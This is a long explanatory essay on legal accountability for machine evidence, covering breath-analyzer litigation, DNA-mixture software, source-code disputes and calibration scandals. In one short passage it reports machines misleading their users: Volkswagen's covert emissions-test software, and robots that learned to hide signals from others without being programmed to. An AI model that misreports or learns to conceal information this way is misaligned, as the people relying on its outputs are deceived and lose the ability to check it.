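# Accountability for AI outputs that no human can vouch for or cross-examine

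## What does it mean to vouch for a machine's output?

Courts and public bodies increasingly act on machine outputs, from measurements of the alcohol in a driver's breath to estimates of the chance that a suspect's DNA is in a mixture. A machine assertion is an output of a machine or program that someone relies on as true. The law of evidence developed for human speakers, and its main way of checking a claim is to require someone to vouch for it and answer questions. This works poorly for machines because a breath analyser cannot answer questions, a chatbot's answers also need checking, and the people around the machine often know only part of what happened inside it.

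At a federal hearing in Grand Rapids, Michigan, in May 2018, a DNA analyst named Amber Smith answered questions about a result from STRmix, a program that interprets samples containing several people's DNA. She was the sponsoring witness, the person who testifies to what an item of evidence is and how it came about, and who can take questions on it. Her report gave a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. It compared the hypothesis that the mixture came from the defendant, Daniel Gissantaner, and two unknown people with the hypothesis that it came from three unknown people.

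The transcript, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan's *Motion Proceedings, Volume II* (2018), shows roughly how far Smith's knowledge reached. She could explain why she had told the program to assume three contributors and why she had left out one of the tested spots on the genome. The signal there measured 23,821 units, under the software's limit of 25,000, but she judged it still too strong to be clean. When defence counsel asked whether she could see the DNA itself, she said, "No, I'm looking at the printout." She also said that the likelihood ratio would absolutely change if she assumed four or five contributors, and that it could potentially go up or down.

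Smith could vouch for what went into the program and what came out, but not for the calculation in between, which produced the number that mattered. None of this counts against her; as she pointed out, nobody sees molecules with the naked eye, and laboratories had validated these processes for years.

### How courts test a human statement

The drafters' notes in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2013) list three ideal conditions for testimony: the witness speaks under oath, in the presence of the judge or jury, and subject to cross-examination, which is questioning by the opposing party to test the testimony. The drafters suspected that the oath had lost some of its force. Presence lets the jury watch the witness's manner and may make it harder to lie about someone in the room. The drafters considered cross-examination the most important of the three, but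 described faith in its power as a "belief, or perhaps hope".

These conditions are meant to expose four weaknesses in testimony. The witness may be insincere, may be ambiguous by using words in a sense the listener does not share, may have a memory that has failed or been reshaped by later events, or may have misperceived the event. An early draft of the same notes, the Advisory Committee on Evidence's *Preliminary Note on Hearsay*, phrased some of these as questions, such as whether what is in the witness's mind is "actually something constructed since the event".

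Suppose a robbery victim tells a police officer that he is "damn sure" the robber is number five in the lineup. Cross-examination might reveal that by "damn sure" he means about 80 percent. If the victim doesn't testify and the officer repeats the remark, the jury may take it to mean 99 percent. The repeated remark is hearsay, a statement made outside the hearing that a party offers to prove that what it says is true. US courts exclude hearsay as a general rule but allow many exceptions because, as the rule's drafters noted, nobody wants to exclude every statement that falls short of the ideal.

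In criminal cases, this protection overlaps with a second one, the confrontation right, which is an accused person's right to face and question the witnesses against them. In the US, the Sixth Amendment guarantees this right. It applies to testimonial statements, meaning statements that someone made chiefly to serve as evidence.

Both protections presuppose a human speaker. Under Federal Rule 801, a "statement" is an assertion that a person made and intended as an assertion. A likelihood ratio from STRmix does not obviously qualify.

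### When the machine is the source

*Machine Testimony* (2017), by the Berkeley law professor Andrea Roth, gives the most systematic account of what the gap leaves untested. Roth first distinguishes machines that carry a person's words from machines that are the source of a claim. If someone emails a friend that John ran the red light, the claim is the writer's, and the email software only transmits it. A court then needs authentication, meaning that the party offering the email must show that it is what they say it is. Once the court is satisfied that the supposed writer wrote it, the remaining doubts are about that person.

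In 2003, officers arrested Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado near the Mexican border, and prosecutors charged him with illegal reentry. He said he had been on the Mexican side. An officer entered GPS coordinates into Google Earth, and the program placed a labelled digital tack on the map, north of the border. The federal appeals court accepted that the tack would have been "classic hearsay" if a person had placed it by hand. But because a program had placed it, the court treated it as the product of a mechanical process, something like a physical object, and held that authentication could deal with any worries about reliability. Roth objects that authentication mostly establishes where the tack came from, and proving that it came from Google Earth does not prove that it is in the right place.

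In this framework, whether an output raises a question of belief depends on how a party uses it. Even a printout from an opaque program raises no such question if a party offers it only to show that the printer had ink. Automatic transcription is one borderline case. It reproduces a speaker's words, but it can garble a heavy accent, so the court is relying on the software as well as the speaker.

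A common objection to treating a machine as a source is that the real speaker is whoever programmed or ran it. Roth answers that designing a machine to report events is not the same as witnessing them. In a 2007 case over a blood test for drugs, another federal appeals court made a similar point about the laboratory's technicians, who could not have independently confirmed or denied that the blood contained drugs because they had only the machine's data. Programmers do shape the result, but teachers also shape a human expert's testimony, and courts don't call those teachers to testify.

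The other objection is that a machine has no mind, so there is nothing in it to believe or disbelieve. Roth considers this irrelevant because the purpose of testing a source is to help the jury reach the right answer, and a jury that trusts a bad thermometer can reach the wrong one whether or not the thermometer has a mind. This seems right, and it has the advantage that courts can decide how to test machine evidence without a theory of machine consciousness.

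Roth then lists the ways a machine assertion can mislead without the listener being able to tell. She calls them black box dangers, and they roughly parallel the four human weaknesses.

Engineers at Volkswagen wrote covert software that made diesel cars report misleading emissions during pollution tests. Such a car is the nearest thing to a lying witness, and it gave false reports because people designed it to. A system can also learn to mislead. In one experiment, robots competing for food learned to suppress signals that would have led other robots to it, although nobody had programmed them to hide anything.

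A machine is **inarticulate** when its output gives the listener the wrong idea, even though the machine may have worked properly. A thermometer in front of an air-conditioning duct correctly reports the temperature of the air around it, but someone who takes the reading as the temperature of the room will be wrong. That error comes from how the machine was operated. Design can also mislead. The Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the US federal courts, warns that DNA-mixture software always reports a result, however poor the sample, so a juror who sees only the number can't tell how good the sample was. Wear can also be the cause, as when a fading display makes an eight look like a six.

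**Analytical unsoundness** is the counterpart of faulty perception, and it has the most varied causes. The fault may be in the design, as in Queensland, Australia, where a coding mistake in DNA software changed the match statistics in several cases, though generally by no more than a factor of ten. It may be in the input, as when police computers have listed a suspect as wanted because nobody had deleted an old, resolved warrant. It may also be in the operation, since an operator who starts a breath test too soon after the suspect has vomited may get a reading of alcohol in the mouth instead of the lungs. For learned systems, Roth imagines a camera trained on 300 street encounters labelled by police. It infers that three handshakes in a row mean a drug deal, a rule that might fit those encounters but fail on the next one.

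Faulty memory has no direct equivalent on this list, although the stale warrant comes close. The examples show that such errors happen but give little indication of how often. Roth argues that someone ought to be able to check machine evidence, and that a human witness may be neither necessary nor sufficient for that. She does not argue that courts should exclude it. Machines took over much of this work because human witnesses were often worse, and for many simple devices the risk of a hidden error is low enough to ignore.

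### Who could vouch, and for what

Four kinds of people might testify about a machine's output: the designer, the person who entered the data, the operator and an outside expert.

Having a program's designer vouch for its output accomplishes little, even though the designer seems the natural choice, as Roth explained in an interview recorded in April 2025 for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal podcast. A programmer can explain in broad strokes how the program works and why, but will usually not know what it reported on earlier runs, how it would respond if someone changed the facts, or how it would hold up under the stress tests that engineers require for software in banks and elevators. Nor does a programmer's presence mean that anyone has carried out a validation study, which measures how often a system errs by testing it on cases whose true answers are known. Large programs also have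 many authors, each of whom may know only a part.

The person who entered the data can say whether the information was true and whether they typed it correctly. This testimony is useful because much of the error arises at this stage, and English criminal law requires proof that the information was accurate before a court may rely on certain computer statements based on it. But this person cannot vouch for what the program did with the information.

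An operator can testify that they set the machine up properly, followed the protocol and saw nothing unusual. Smith both operated the machine and entered the data, so she had to defend her own judgment calls. If she had chosen the wrong number of contributors, cross-examination had a fair chance of revealing it. But she could not have seen a coding mistake like the one in Queensland, so even skilled questioning of her could not have revealed it.

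That leaves the outside expert, who can in principle read a program's source code (its human-readable instructions) and run tests that the developer did not. Even a thorough expert may be unable to connect a general fault to a particular result. Roth's *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* describes a software expert who reviewed the code of a breath-alcohol device in New Jersey. He documented 19,500 errors and thought nine of them could affect a reading, but he could not say with reasonable certainty that any had caused a false reading in the case at hand. The court admitted the reading and ordered future changes to the program.

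Each of these people can vouch for a piece, but together they may still be unable to vouch for the whole output. A witness may also make the output look better tested than it is. US courts hold expert witnesses to Federal Rule 702, which requires sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. When an expert relies on a program, courts generally treat the program as part of the expert's method, even if the expert does little more than read out the result. The problem also arises outside forensic laboratories. *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* (CBS News, September 2026) describes an expert in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit who had used ChatGPT to help create his report. A lawyer can ask such a witness why he trusted the tool, but the witness cannot say what produced its answer.

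Part of the problem lies with cross-examination, which has an old weakness that machines make harder to overlook. Roth argued in *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law* (2023) that courts rely on it too heavily even for human witnesses. An honest eyewitness who has picked out the wrong man will give the same confident answers as one who has picked out the right one.

### Why nobody can explain an output

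When people say that nobody can explain an AI's output, they could be describing at least three different situations, which the scholar Jenna Burrell distinguished in a paper summarised by the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016). Each situation rules out different people as witnesses.

Sometimes outside experts cannot vouch for a program's output because the company keeps the program secret, even though its designer could explain it. Roth said in the 2025 interview that researchers at Berkeley had asked for licences to study the two leading DNA-mixture programs. The maker of TrueAllele refused, and the licence for STRmix came with conditions that she called impossible. A court order or a change in the rules can end this kind of secrecy.

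Sometimes people cannot check a machine's output because they lack the skill. TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code, and access to the code alone would not help a defence lawyer or judge understand its output. The remedy is an expert with enough time and money to examine the code, but many defendants do not have one.

The hardest case is a learned model that its own developers cannot interpret. The developers of a deep neural network write its learning procedure, but that procedure sets the enormous number of numerical values that determine each output. No person chose those values or can say what each one is for. Even an expert developer who discloses everything and answers every question honestly can be unable to say why the model gave one answer and not another. Roth expects this to become normal for advanced systems, because their makers want them to find solutions that nobody programmed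 in.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and the law professor Brandon Garrett argue that courts don't have to accept this. They have called for public bodies to use only algorithms whose reasoning people can follow, and they maintain that doing so would not reduce accuracy. Roth would prefer such a system but is unsure about the accuracy claim and doubts that legislatures will require one. The accuracy question matters because, if a readable model would work equally well, a developer who brings an unreadable one to court has chosen to do so and is much easier to hold accountable for that choice.

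## How did courts come to accept breath analyzers?

American courts accepted breath-alcohol machines long before they ran on software. In 1960 a New Jersey appeals court held that the Drunkometer was reliable enough for its readings to count as evidence, and four years later the state's supreme court held the same of several rival devices. A retired judge traced this history in a report that Justice Timpone (2018) attached to the supreme court's later ruling in *State v. Eileen Cassidy*.

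Legislatures then gave the readings more weight. Justice Hoens (2008), in *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al*, described how New Jersey did this. A 1951 law created a presumption of intoxication at a blood alcohol level of 0.15 percent, partly so that prosecutors would need less expert testimony. In 1983 the legislature made driving at 0.10 percent an offence in itself, and later lowered the limit to 0.08. From then on a reading could convict a driver without any other evidence of impairment, so defence lawyers had reason to challenge the machine.

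### How a breath test produces a number

Modern machines measure alcohol by one of two methods, or both. In the infrared method, the driver's breath fills a small chamber and the machine shines infrared light through it. Alcohol absorbs some of this light, so the more alcohol the breath contains, the less light reaches the detector. If I₀ is the amount of light that gets through clean air and I is the amount that gets through the breath, the concentration of alcohol is ln(I₀/I) divided by kL, where L is the length of the light's path and k is how strongly alcohol absorbs light of the wavelength used. In practice, technicians calibrate the machine by testing it on samples of known alcohol concentration.

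In the fuel-cell method, a catalyst oxidises the alcohol in a small part of the sample, which produces an electric current. The current rises to a peak and dies away. The total charge, which is the area under the curve of current over time, is proportional to the amount of alcohol.

The Alcotest 7110, the machine at issue in *Chun*, uses both methods on every breath. Its software is also designed to measure air from deep in the lungs, because the first air out comes from the mouth and throat and has had little contact with the blood. The infrared program averages its first two readings, averages the result with the third, and so on, which gives the last reading half the weight. The defendants objected that this was not really an average. The court agreed but approved the method, because the last air out is the best guide to the level of alcohol in the blood.

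### The blood-to-breath ratio

New Jersey's main drunk-driving offence concerns alcohol in the blood, but a breath analyzer measures alcohol in the breath. Its estimate of blood alcohol is based on the assumption that blood contains 2,100 times as much alcohol as the same volume of deep-lung air. The true ratio varies between people, and this can matter a great deal near the legal limit.

A breath analyzer reports 0.08, meaning 0.08 grams of alcohol in 100 millilitres of blood, when it measures the equivalent of 0.08 grams in 210 litres of breath. This conversion assumes that blood contains 2,100 times as much alcohol as the same volume of breath. If a driver's true ratio is 1,700, a reading of 0.08 corresponds to a blood level of 0.08 × 1,700 ÷ 2,100, or about 0.065, which is legal. If the ratio is 2,400, the blood level is about 0.091. The first driver would need a reading of almost 0.099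 before their blood level reached 0.08.

The *Chun* defendants argued that this made the machine unreliable. The court disagreed because the evidence showed that the ratio underestimates blood alcohol for the vast majority of people, as one of the defence's own experts conceded. Hoens accepted that the ratio might disadvantage a small number of drivers. The court's argument is a reasonable defence of the ratio as a general policy, but it does little to help the driver whose ratio is 1,700, because testing the machine would not identify that driver.

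Many legislatures have avoided the problem by defining the offence in terms of breath. California's statute, for example, covers 0.08 grams of alcohol per 210 litres of breath as well as per 100 millilitres of blood. In *People v. Bransford* (1994), the state's supreme court held that a driver charged under it could not rely on an unusual personal ratio. English law sets a separate breath limit of 35 micrograms per 100 millilitres. These laws make the ratio legally irrelevant without showing that it is right for everyone. The machine only has to measure the breath correctly, which people can check directly.

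### The safeguards around the machine

In 1984 the New Jersey Supreme Court set three conditions for admitting a breath reading. The machine had to be in working order and periodically inspected, the operator had to be certified, and the test had to follow the official instructions. None of these conditions required a witness who could explain how the machine worked internally.

The Alcotest procedure that Hoens described shows how the conditions came to be applied in practice. The state first approves a model. A certified operator then watches the driver for 20 minutes, and restarts the wait if the driver swallows something or regurgitates, because alcohol left in the mouth would inflate the reading. The machine tests the room air for contamination. It then measures vapour from a solution with a known concentration of 0.10, and continues only if the result is between 0.095 and 0.105. The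 driver gives two breaths at least two minutes apart, with a test of clean air between them, and the machine then measures the known solution again.

The machine measures each of two breaths in two ways, giving four readings. If they agree closely enough, it reports the lowest and drops the third decimal place, so 0.089 becomes 0.08. Otherwise, it requires a third breath.

A trial judge in an earlier case had misdescribed how far apart breath readings could be, in a way that doubled the permitted spread. The director of the state's forensic laboratory knew that the description was mathematically wrong, but the state still had the manufacturer, Draeger, reprogram the machines to use the wider range. The director wanted fewer third tests, and after the change there were almost none.

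The supreme court restored the narrower range, which required every reading to be within 5 percent of the average or within 0.005 of it, whichever is wider. In one of the court's examples, the readings are 0.089, 0.080, 0.091 and 0.084, with an average of 0.086. The permitted range is therefore 0.081 to 0.091, and the 0.080 reading makes the whole test invalid. The court ordered prosecutors to redo this calculation in every pending case with two breath samples. The problem came out through testimony and a comparison of results from before and after the change, so finding it did not require reading any code.

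The Massachusetts State Police's *Breath Test Operator's Manual* (2026) still requires operators to qualify by passing a written exam and completing a training test on the machine.

### The fight over source code

Draeger at first refused to show anyone the Alcotest's source code, so the retired judge whom the supreme court had appointed to hear the evidence had to rely on black-box testing, in which people give a machine samples of known strength and check whether it measures them correctly. Hoens saw considerable force in the argument that how a machine works matters little if its results are consistently correct. But once Draeger joined the case, the court decided that the constitutional stakes justified examining the code. Each side chose a software firm to do this, and ten more days of testimony followed.

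The most serious error found was a buffer overflow, in which a program tries to store more data than it has room for. After a third breath the machine had six readings to compare, but the programmer had left space for only four. If the fuel-cell reading from the second breath was the lowest, the machine left it out and reported the next lowest, to the driver's disadvantage. Draeger's own expert found the error, and the Draeger programmer Brian Shaffer admitted making it. The court noted that perhaps 5 percent of drivers would ordinarily need a third breath. The printout listed all six readings correctly, so the right result could be worked out afterwards.

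The review also showed that someone had disabled a feature meant to shut the machine down after a catastrophic error. The experts mostly thought that without it the machine would freeze rather than print a wrong number. The defence expert listed thousands of errors, most of which the court regarded as matters of style.

Near the end of his testimony, Shaffer revealed that the program adjusts for ageing fuel cells, an important feature that both firms missed. An old cell reacts more slowly, so the machine stops measuring before the current has died away and misses part of the alcohol. When the test on the known solution shows signs of this, the program can raise the driver's fuel-cell reading by up to a quarter of the gap between it and the infrared reading. Draeger had advertised the two measurements as completely independent, but this adjustment can make the fuel-cell reading depend partly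 on the infrared one.

The court still accepted the adjustment. The machine had measured known samples correctly, and its fuel-cell readings were sometimes higher than its infrared ones, which would be odd if the program existed to raise the fuel-cell readings to match. Without Shaffer, who understood the code, the court might never have learned of the adjustment, but it relied on test results rather than his understanding to decide that the adjustment was acceptable.

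The court admitted the Alcotest's results on a long list of conditions. The state had to:

- correct the overflow and the permitted spread, and turn error detection back on
- lock the software so that only Draeger could change it, and give specific public notice of any changes
- recalibrate every machine twice a year instead of once
- give each defendant twelve documents about the machine's condition, and put the main ones into evidence
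- make the operator available for questioning
- build a central database of test results that defendants could use.

Draeger had to offer training to defence lawyers. Until new software arrived, prosecutors had to work out the correct result of any three-breath test on a worksheet. They may have needed those worksheets for a long time, because the report attached to *Cassidy* found that New Jersey was still using the same software version in 2018, ten years after the court ordered the changes.

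Minnesota had a similar fight over another machine, the Intoxilyzer 5000EN. In *State v. Underdahl* (2009), the state's supreme court held that defendants could not get the source code just by asserting that it might contain errors. The court granted access to a defendant who had filed expert material on how faults in the code could matter, but not to one who had filed no such material. After experts had examined the code, a trial judge considered the results for thousands of drivers together and found the machine's numerical readings reliable. The supreme court upheld that finding in 2012. The main exception was the message that a driver had not blown hard or long enough, which in one software version needed support from other evidence.

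Neither state's courts rejected the machine. The reviews found faults, and in New Jersey at least one of them could have changed a driver's result. But the reviews took months of expert work, which no ordinary drunk-driving defendant could pay for, and they were practical only because so many cases depended on the same software.

### When calibration failed

The larger scandals came from calibration rather than code. To calibrate a machine, a technician adjusts it and checks it against samples of known strength. Nobody in *Chun* had seriously contested this step.

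To calibrate an Alcotest, a State Police coordinator heated alcohol solutions to about 34 degrees Celsius, so that they gave off a vapour resembling human breath, and had to check the temperature with a thermometer traceable to the standards of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US federal measurement agency. An expert in *Cassidy* testified that an undetected error of one degree would make later readings wrong by 7 percent. That would be enough to lift a true reading of 0.075 over the legal limit.

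Coordinators signed a certificate that they had followed every step. In one certificate that the New Jersey Courts quoted in a 2018 appeal, the signer acknowledges being subject to punishment for wilfully false statements. This is a little like an oath, but the defendant usually doesn't get to question the signer.

In 2016 prosecutors charged a coordinator named Marc Dennis with skipping the thermometer check on three machines and falsely certifying that he had done it. He had calibrated many other machines too, and 20,667 people had given breath samples on machines he was responsible for. The problem became public through the criminal case, not because a defendant had spotted something wrong with a reading. One defendant, Eileen Cassidy, had pleaded guilty solely because of her Alcotest result.

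The state argued that the missing check didn't matter, since two other probes also measured the temperature. But Draeger had made and calibrated both of them. Thomas Brettell, who had designed the procedure, testified that he had added the outside thermometer in case there was "a bias or an error in Draeger's laboratory". The court found this persuasive and ruled that results from machines calibrated without the thermometer were inadmissible. This seems to me the strongest part of the ruling's reasoning

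, because several checks that share one source can all be wrong together.

Timpone also recommended, but did not order, that coordinators record the thermometer's readings from then on. In 2022 the New Jersey Courts rejected a driver's argument that *Cassidy* required the state to produce such a record. The state's supreme court was still dealing with the consequences of Dennis's certificates when Justice Noriega (2024) wrote for a unanimous court in *State v. Thomas Zingis*.

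Massachusetts courts admitted breath results without question until 2015, when the state's highest court ruled that defendants could challenge the science behind them. Hundreds of defendants then challenged a newer machine, the Alcotest 9510, in a joint case. *Decision casts doubt on 'thousands' of OUI cases* (2017) reported that the judge rejected the more fundamental attacks on the machine but found that the state's Office of Alcohol Testing had no written calibration procedure until September 2014. Before then, its scientists had passed the method on by "word of mouth around the lab". The judge therefore presumed that results from machines calibrated before that date were unreliable, although prosecutors could try to prove otherwise in individual cases.

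That exception exposed a much bigger problem, the office's failure to disclose records. Justice Gaziano (2023), in *Commonwealth vs. Lindsey A. Hallinan*, explained that the office had usually sent courts its records with an affidavit so that its staff did not have to testify. Under the exception, prosecutors needed its scientists in court to get particular results admitted. At an August 2017 hearing where one of them testified, a judge determined that the office had failed to disclose worksheets showing that the machine in question had failed calibration tests. At about the same time, a public records request produced many more documents than the office had given the court.

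The office had handed over 1,976 worksheets, only eleven of which showed a failed calibration, and had intentionally withheld another 432 that showed one. Its head told investigators that the failures were irrelevant because no driver had been tested on a machine until it passed calibration. That argument has some merit, but a defendant would want to ask about a machine's history of failures, and a court order had covered the withheld worksheets.

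The court ruled that the roughly 27,000 affected defendants no longer had to prove the government's misconduct one by one, and it excluded the affected results from future trials. The exclusion covered June 2011 to April 2019. The slip opinion applied these dates to the breath tests, but the published wording, which the Massachusetts Appeals Court (2024) quoted, applies them to the machine's last calibration.

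The ruling did not overturn every conviction. In a case where the driver had crashed into a house and admitted drinking, the Massachusetts Appeals Court (2025) refused to reverse the conviction automatically, because the other evidence was overwhelming. Bernard, O'Sullivan and Rall (2023), in *MA Breath Test Litigation, OAT, and Steps Forward*, noted that breath test results had been admissible again since January 2022 and that all of the state's district attorneys had resumed using them.

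### Why this works for breath

These safeguards let courts use a machine without a witness who understood its code, because they replaced one hard question with several easier ones that witnesses could answer from what they did or saw. A chemist can vouch for the strength of a solution, a coordinator for the calibration and an operator for the 20-minute wait. Hoens acknowledged that questioning the operator would do little to test the reading itself, which is partly why the court examined the machine so thoroughly in a single proceeding.

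A breath analyzer measures one physical quantity, which makes it much easier to test. A laboratory can prepare a sample with a known alcohol content, and New Jersey's coordinators test each machine at several concentrations, including 0.04, 0.08 and 0.16. If the machine is accurate at those concentrations, it is probably accurate between them. The operator can also check the same machine against a known sample minutes before and after testing a driver. There is no comparable reference sample for checking a DNA program's likelihood ratio.

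Even for breath analyzers, testing with known samples reveals only the errors those samples can trigger. It would not have exposed the buffer overflow, which arose only after a third breath and affected the choice between readings, not the readings themselves. It also cannot reveal a driver's unusual blood-to-breath ratio, because the test solution contains no blood. And it is useless if the person responsible skips the check or hides a failure. Cross-examination is well suited to that last problem, because the witness knows what happened. In most cases, though, nobody questions the witness. Hallinan, for example, gave up her trial after her lawyer saw a reading of 0.23 and told her the case was unwinnable.

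## What happens when software gives an opinion that experts cannot recompute?

A likelihood ratio from DNA software known as probabilistic genotyping is closer to an expert's opinion than to a breath-test reading. It depends on both the sample and a statistical model, and reasonable models can give different numbers, so no reference sample can show whether the number is right. Analysts can't check it by hand either, because laboratories adopted the software for samples that people can't interpret reliably without it.

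### Why a mixed sample is ambiguous

A forensic DNA test examines a fixed set of places on the genome, called loci, where a stretch of DNA varies in length from person to person. Each length variant is called an allele. A person inherits one allele from each parent, so they have at most two at each locus. The laboratory copies these stretches millions of times and sorts the copies by length, which produces a chart with a peak for each allele. If the DNA comes from one person, an analyst can read one or two peaks at each locus and compare them with the suspect's.

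Suppose instead that two people handled a gun, and the chart shows three peaks at one locus, for alleles 12, 14 and 15. One person might have 12 and 14, and the other might have either two copies of 15 or 14 and 15. Even if every peak is real and none is missing, six pairs of profiles fit, and the test has about 20 other loci. The heights of the peaks help, because someone who left more DNA usually produces taller peaks, but they rarely show which pair is correct when one person left very little.

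The New Jersey Appellate Division, in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), listed further complications. Copying creates small false peaks, known as stutter, beside the real ones. In a faint sample, an allele may not show up (drop-out), or a stray fragment from elsewhere may appear (drop-in). Often, no one can tell how many people contributed.

### How the program reaches a number

Probabilistic genotyping programs don't choose one explanation of the chart. They weigh a very large number of them. Lemieux (2025), in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*, a ruling that admitted STRmix results in a quadruple-murder case, described how STRmix generates millions of hypothetical profiles and evaluates them against the sample. It does this with a guided random search called Markov chain Monte Carlo, which works roughly like this:

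1. The analyst supplies the peaks and the assumed number of contributors.
2. The program guesses a complete explanation: a profile for each contributor, how much DNA each one left and how badly it has degraded.
3. It calculates the peaks that this explanation predicts and scores them against the real ones.
4. It changes the guess slightly and scores it again. It moves to the new guess if the fit is better, and sometimes even if it is worse, so that it doesn't get stuck on the first decent explanation.
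5. After a great many rounds, the share of time it has spent on each combination of profiles becomes that combination's weight.

The program then uses the weights to calculate how probable the peaks are if the suspect is one of the contributors, and how probable they are if an unknown person took the suspect's place. The second calculation also uses the frequency of each allele in a reference population. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. Because the search is random, a second run on the same sample usually gives a somewhat different ratio.

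A likelihood ratio tells a jury how far to move from what it already believed:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds that the suspect contributed, judged on everything except the DNA, and the posterior odds are the odds once the DNA is included. If the prior odds are 1 to 1,000 and the likelihood ratio is a million, the posterior odds are 1,000 to 1 that the suspect contributed. If the likelihood ratio is only 100, they are 1 to 10. That DNA result strengthens the prosecution's case a lot, but the suspect probably still isn't a contributor.

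People in court often skip the prior odds. The Monmouth County Prosecutor's brief in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (2025) quotes an appeals court's account of an earlier gun case, in which an analyst testified that DNA on a magazine was "approximately 57.4 quadrillion times more likely" to be the defendant's than an unknown person's. That is a statement about posterior odds, which the program does not calculate. The analyst could properly have said that the peaks were 57.4 quadrillion times more probable if the defendant had contributed than if an unknown person had. The *Pickett* opinion contains the same error in its definition of the likelihood ratio. The error hardly matters when the number is in the quadrillions, but with a likelihood ratio of 100 and the prior odds above, it would misstate posterior odds of 1 to 10 as 100 to 1.

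### Two programs, one sample

In a federal drug case in California, the two leading programs were used to analyse DNA from the same drug package. Both results favoured the defendant, but they differed in strength by a factor of at least 50,000. According to STRmix, the evidence was 24 times more probable if he had not contributed. According to TrueAllele, it was between 1.2 million and 16.7 million times more probable, depending on the reference population. William Thompson (2023) investigated why the results differed in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*.

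How much this matters depends on the other evidence. If the prior odds that he contributed were 1 to 1,000, STRmix's result makes them 1 to 24,000 and TrueAllele's makes them 1 to 1.2 billion or longer. Either way, he almost certainly didn't contribute. But if the other evidence were strong enough to make the prior odds 10 to 1 that he contributed, STRmix's result would leave a 29 percent chance that he did, and TrueAllele's would leave a chance of less than one in 100,000.

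Thompson went through the results locus by locus and traced the gap to several modelling choices. One was the analytic threshold, the height below which a laboratory treats a peak as noise. Another was each program's estimate of how much of the DNA came from each person. That estimate matters when an allele is missing, because an allele from someone who left very little DNA can easily go undetected. The models' settings also differed subtly, and at some loci TrueAllele assigned likelihood ratios by a procedure that Thompson considered ad hoc. A program multiplies the results from separate loci, so small differences compound. Over 21 loci, an average difference of about 1.7-fold per locus is enough to produce a 50,000-fold gap.

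In their *Commentary on* Thompson's article, TrueAllele's creator, Mark Perlin, and his co-authors Butt and Wilson offered a simpler explanation, that the programs had received different amounts of data. TrueAllele models the noise instead of cutting it off at a threshold, so it used 210 peaks across all 21 loci. STRmix, with a threshold of 40 units, used 24 peaks at 14 loci. The three reran STRmix at other thresholds, and at 10 units it gave an odds factor of 4.8 million against the defendant, much closer to TrueAllele's figure. They also said the supposedly ad hoc procedure rested on a validation study of missing alleles.

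This probably explains most of the gap. But the same experiment also supports Thompson's broader complaint that these results rest on "a lattice of contestable assumptions". Lowering the threshold from 90 units to 20 raised STRmix's likelihood ratio for the same sample from 3.35 to 30.5 million, a factor of about nine million. Lowering it further, to 10, added more peaks but weakened the result. A person has to choose that threshold, and STRmix's developers object to varying it case by case. They argue that a laboratory should base it on whether the extra peaks are reliable, not on the resulting likelihood ratios. That sensibly guards against choosing a threshold to get a preferred answer, but it doesn't show how much the answer would have changed under another reasonable threshold.

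No judge had to decide between the two numbers, because the prosecutor dropped the more serious charge and the defendant pleaded guilty under an agreement in March 2023. The case isn't typical. The 2026 review *DNA Mixture Deconvolution* describes comparisons in which STRmix and EuroForMix, a program whose code anyone can read, generally gave likelihood ratios for mixtures within a factor of ten of each other. Perlin and his co-authors accept that programs often give similar results when there is plenty of DNA. Large disagreements seem most likely with faint samples, which are also the ones people are least able to interpret for themselves.

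### The fight over TrueAllele's code

In April 2017, two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Officers arrested Corey Pickett and another man nearby and found a revolver and a ski mask along Pickett's escape route. Traditional analysis showed that Pickett was the main source of the DNA in two samples from the mask. The samples from the gun were too poor for traditional analysis, so prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, the company that makes the TrueAllele software. Its analysis linked Pickett to the gun and did not identify the other man in any of the samples.

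At the time, New Jersey's criminal courts used the *Frye* test, which requires a new scientific method to be generally accepted in its field. Perlin testified about TrueAllele for two days. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for the source code, design documents, bug records and a history of changes.

Cybergenetics objected that the code was a trade secret. Perlin said that at least ten other groups had developed similar software and that secrecy gave the company an advantage over them. The company offered to let a defence expert look at the code, but under video surveillance, with handwritten notes only and with automatic liability of $1 million for any breach. Perlin estimated that someone reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years to read all 170,000 lines. The trial judge denied the defence's request.

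The New Jersey Appellate Division reversed that decision in February 2021. It accepted that the code was a trade secret, but reasoned that the law is meant to protect such secrets from business competitors, not to hide relevant information from someone accused of a crime. A protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it, could protect the secret while giving the defendant access. The court pointed out that a model order for patent cases in northern California contains no automatic financial penalty and lets reviewers print parts of the code. It also cited Perlin's own estimate that inspecting the code with pen and paper would take eight years, and reasoned that the company's offer therefore did not allow a meaningful inspection.

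Under the ruling, a defendant can get the code only by showing a particular need for it. The judge then considers whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how to protect the company's property and anything unusual about the case. Pickett met this test largely because Nathan Adams, a systems engineer who had reviewed two other DNA programs, explained in detail what he needed and why. The ruling covered only the hearing on reliability, not the confrontation right at trial, which a New York court had considered for the same program in *People v. Wakefield*.

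Eighteen courts had previously refused access to TrueAllele's code. The Markup reported in *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021) that Cybergenetics counted 20 unsuccessful attempts by defence teams. The New Jersey judges were unimpressed by this record. The earlier rulings were less independent than their number suggests, since several relied on a 2012 Pennsylvania decision, which itself relied on Perlin's testimony and on two studies he had co-written. Of the seven peer-reviewed validation studies that the New Jersey judges counted, Perlin was an author of six and had advised on the seventh.

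### How the known errors came to light

The court relied heavily on errors in two other programs, but they don't support its argument equally well.

New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool, or FST, and used it in thousands of prosecutions. After a federal judge ordered disclosure of its code, reviewers found a function that removed a locus from the calculation, without notifying the analyst, if certain allele frequencies there added up to more than 0.97. The reviewers found no mention of the function in FST's publications or validation materials, and the developers may have added it after the validation study. The New Jersey Appellate Division concluded that the function had made FST overestimate the likelihood of guilt. The medical examiner's office announced that it would phase out FST.

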